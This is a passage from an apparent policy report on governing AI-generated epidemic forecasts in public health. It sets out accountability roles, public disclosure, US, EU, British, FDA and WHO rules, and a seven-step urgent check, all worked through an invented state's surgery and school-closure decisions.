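Somebody also has to be responsible. The British guide names four roles: a commissioner who asks for the analysis, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it and an approver who signs it off. A committee may fill a role, but one named individual is accountable for each. In a small project one person may hold several roles, but the analyst cannot also be the assurer. OMB similarly requires a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the AI, and a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

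In the invented state, the health director could be the commissioner and the state epidemiologist the approver. One analyst would run the AI and another, the assurer, would check it. A department with only one analyst could borrow a second from a university or a neighbouring state. A second chatbot cannot be the assurer, because nobody can hold it to account. The vendor should not be the assurer either. In the commentary covered by CIDRAP, Adirim and Molten warn that vendors and the agencies that adopt their tools often play down the risks.

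### What to tell the public

The department should tell the public what it used the AI for, how accurate the AI's past forecasts were, who made the decision and what would reverse it. It should also explain in advance that the precaution will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, because people who hear this only after a quiet fortnight may take it for an excuse. At a 24% chance of overload, hospitals would have coped without the suspension about three times out of four. Even so, suspending surgery 20 times would cost $40 million, compared with about $77 million on average for carrying on all 20 times.

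The Government Analysis Function also recommends that British departments publish a list, at least once a year, of the models behind their most important decisions. Departments may leave a model out if publication would do more harm than good, for example because people might change their behaviour. In an epidemic, that could cover almost any forecast, since a warning of full hospitals is likely to keep some people at home. A health department should be very reluctant to use the exception, because the change in behaviour is often welcome and secrecy would prevent outsiders from finding errors.

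### What official rules require

Most current official rules base the amount of checking on how much a decision depends on the AI and how much harm an error could do. They differ in who has to follow them, and none of those described here sets a level of accuracy below which an agency must stop using the AI.

The US federal rules are the most specific. Under OMB's memorandum, an AI use is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, human health and safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. The agency must test the AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and stop using it if it does not meet the requirements. An agency that cannot see the model's code may test the model by asking it questions and observing the answers, which is how a health department would have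 to test a commercial chatbot.

Much depends on the words "principal basis". OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes patient diagnosis and hiring decisions, but not epidemic forecasting. Even a listed use may not count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the federal personnel agency considers AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely to fall outside the stricter category. A health agency could similarly argue, sometimes correctly, that its AI only informs the experts.

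The *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the department's divisions, including CDC, until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI. They were to stop using any tool that missed the deadline until it complied. This stopping rule is firm but concerns only procedure, so a forecaster with complete paperwork and 60% coverage could pass.

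The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties on high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS says the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. These uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The education category mainly covers decisions about individual students, such as admissions and grades, so an AI that advises a ministry to close every school probably falls outside it.

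In Britain, the AQuA Book applies to all government analysis, including AI. Some requirements, such as independent checking, are mandatory, but most are "comply or explain". For AI and other models whose workings nobody can inspect, it recommends automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, thresholds for retraining and regular reports on the model's performance. Of the rules compared here, it comes closest to what a health department needs, although it leaves the thresholds to each department.

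The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest method for matching evidence to use, but it is meant for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. The method is set out in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes it as a seven-step process for establishing whether an AI's output is credible for one specific "context of use". Showing that a model is credible for one question does not establish that it is credible for another. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) notes that the guidance was still a non-binding draft in October 2026.

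The World Health Organization has also published guidance on AI for health. It consists mainly of ethical principles, such as transparency and human accountability, and does not bind governments.

None of these rules would bind the invented state's health department. It would have to adopt the useful parts itself, preferably OMB's requirements for an independent reviewer and a signature, the British guide's decisions log and expiry date, and the FDA's practice of judging a model for one use at a time.

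### The first day and the cost of delay

Officials may have little time for these checks in an epidemic. At growth of 50% a week, the state's admissions would go from 400 to 1,000 in about 16 days. If hospitals need a week to free the beds, the department has about nine days to decide whether to continue surgery. Three days of checking would fit into that, but if checking took three weeks, surgery would continue by default.

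British officials have a short procedure for such cases. The Government Data Quality Hub's *Urgent data quality assurance guidance* (2021) sets out minimum checks, as a last resort, for when acting slowly is riskier than working with poor data. Its advice is to start with what matters most to the user, look for missing, duplicated or outdated records, compare the result with similar analyses, and state frankly what nobody had time to check. For an AI forecast, one analyst should be able to do the following on the first day:

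1. Lodge the forecast, with its target, week, intervals and the version of the AI.
2. Compare the latest admissions figure that the AI used with the department's own copy.
3. Convert the interval into weekly growth rates and compare them with recent weeks.
4. Set the forecast next to an ensemble, or next to a baseline if there is no ensemble.
5. Ask the AI the same question twice more, in new sessions and different words.
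6. Look up how often its past intervals contained the outcome.
7. Write down what is still unchecked and when the department will look again.

In the invented state, the official would find at the fourth step that the AI's estimate of the chance of overload is 5%, below the 12.5% threshold, and the ensemble's is 25%, above it. The sixth step would show why the department should not rely on the AI's estimate. By the evening, the official would have enough evidence to suspend surgery.

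More checking is worth the time only if it could change the decision. Every plausible value for the AI's coverage already leads to suspension, so the department does not need another ten forecasts to measure it more precisely. It would do better to spend the next day on the cost estimates, which could still reverse the decision.

The state can prepare to close schools while the slower checks on closure are still running. It can arrange childcare for hospital staff, warn parents and print lesson packs, then call these steps off without much harm, so they need much less evidence than the closure itself. If the independent modellers support closure five days later, the state will have lost little time.

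OMB also lets a federal agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or block critical operations. The officer must track the waiver, and the agency must normally publish a summary with its justification. A state could adopt the same arrangement, so that officials can act quickly in an emergency but a named person must still explain the waiver.

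Ignoring good advice also costs money. If the true chance of overload is 24%, continuing surgery costs the state an average of $1.8 million more than suspending it. Following a false alarm costs at most $2 million, and officials will hear about it from the patients whose operations they cancelled. They are much less likely to hear about a sound warning they didn't act on, so a department that scores its AI's forecasts should also score the ones it ignored.
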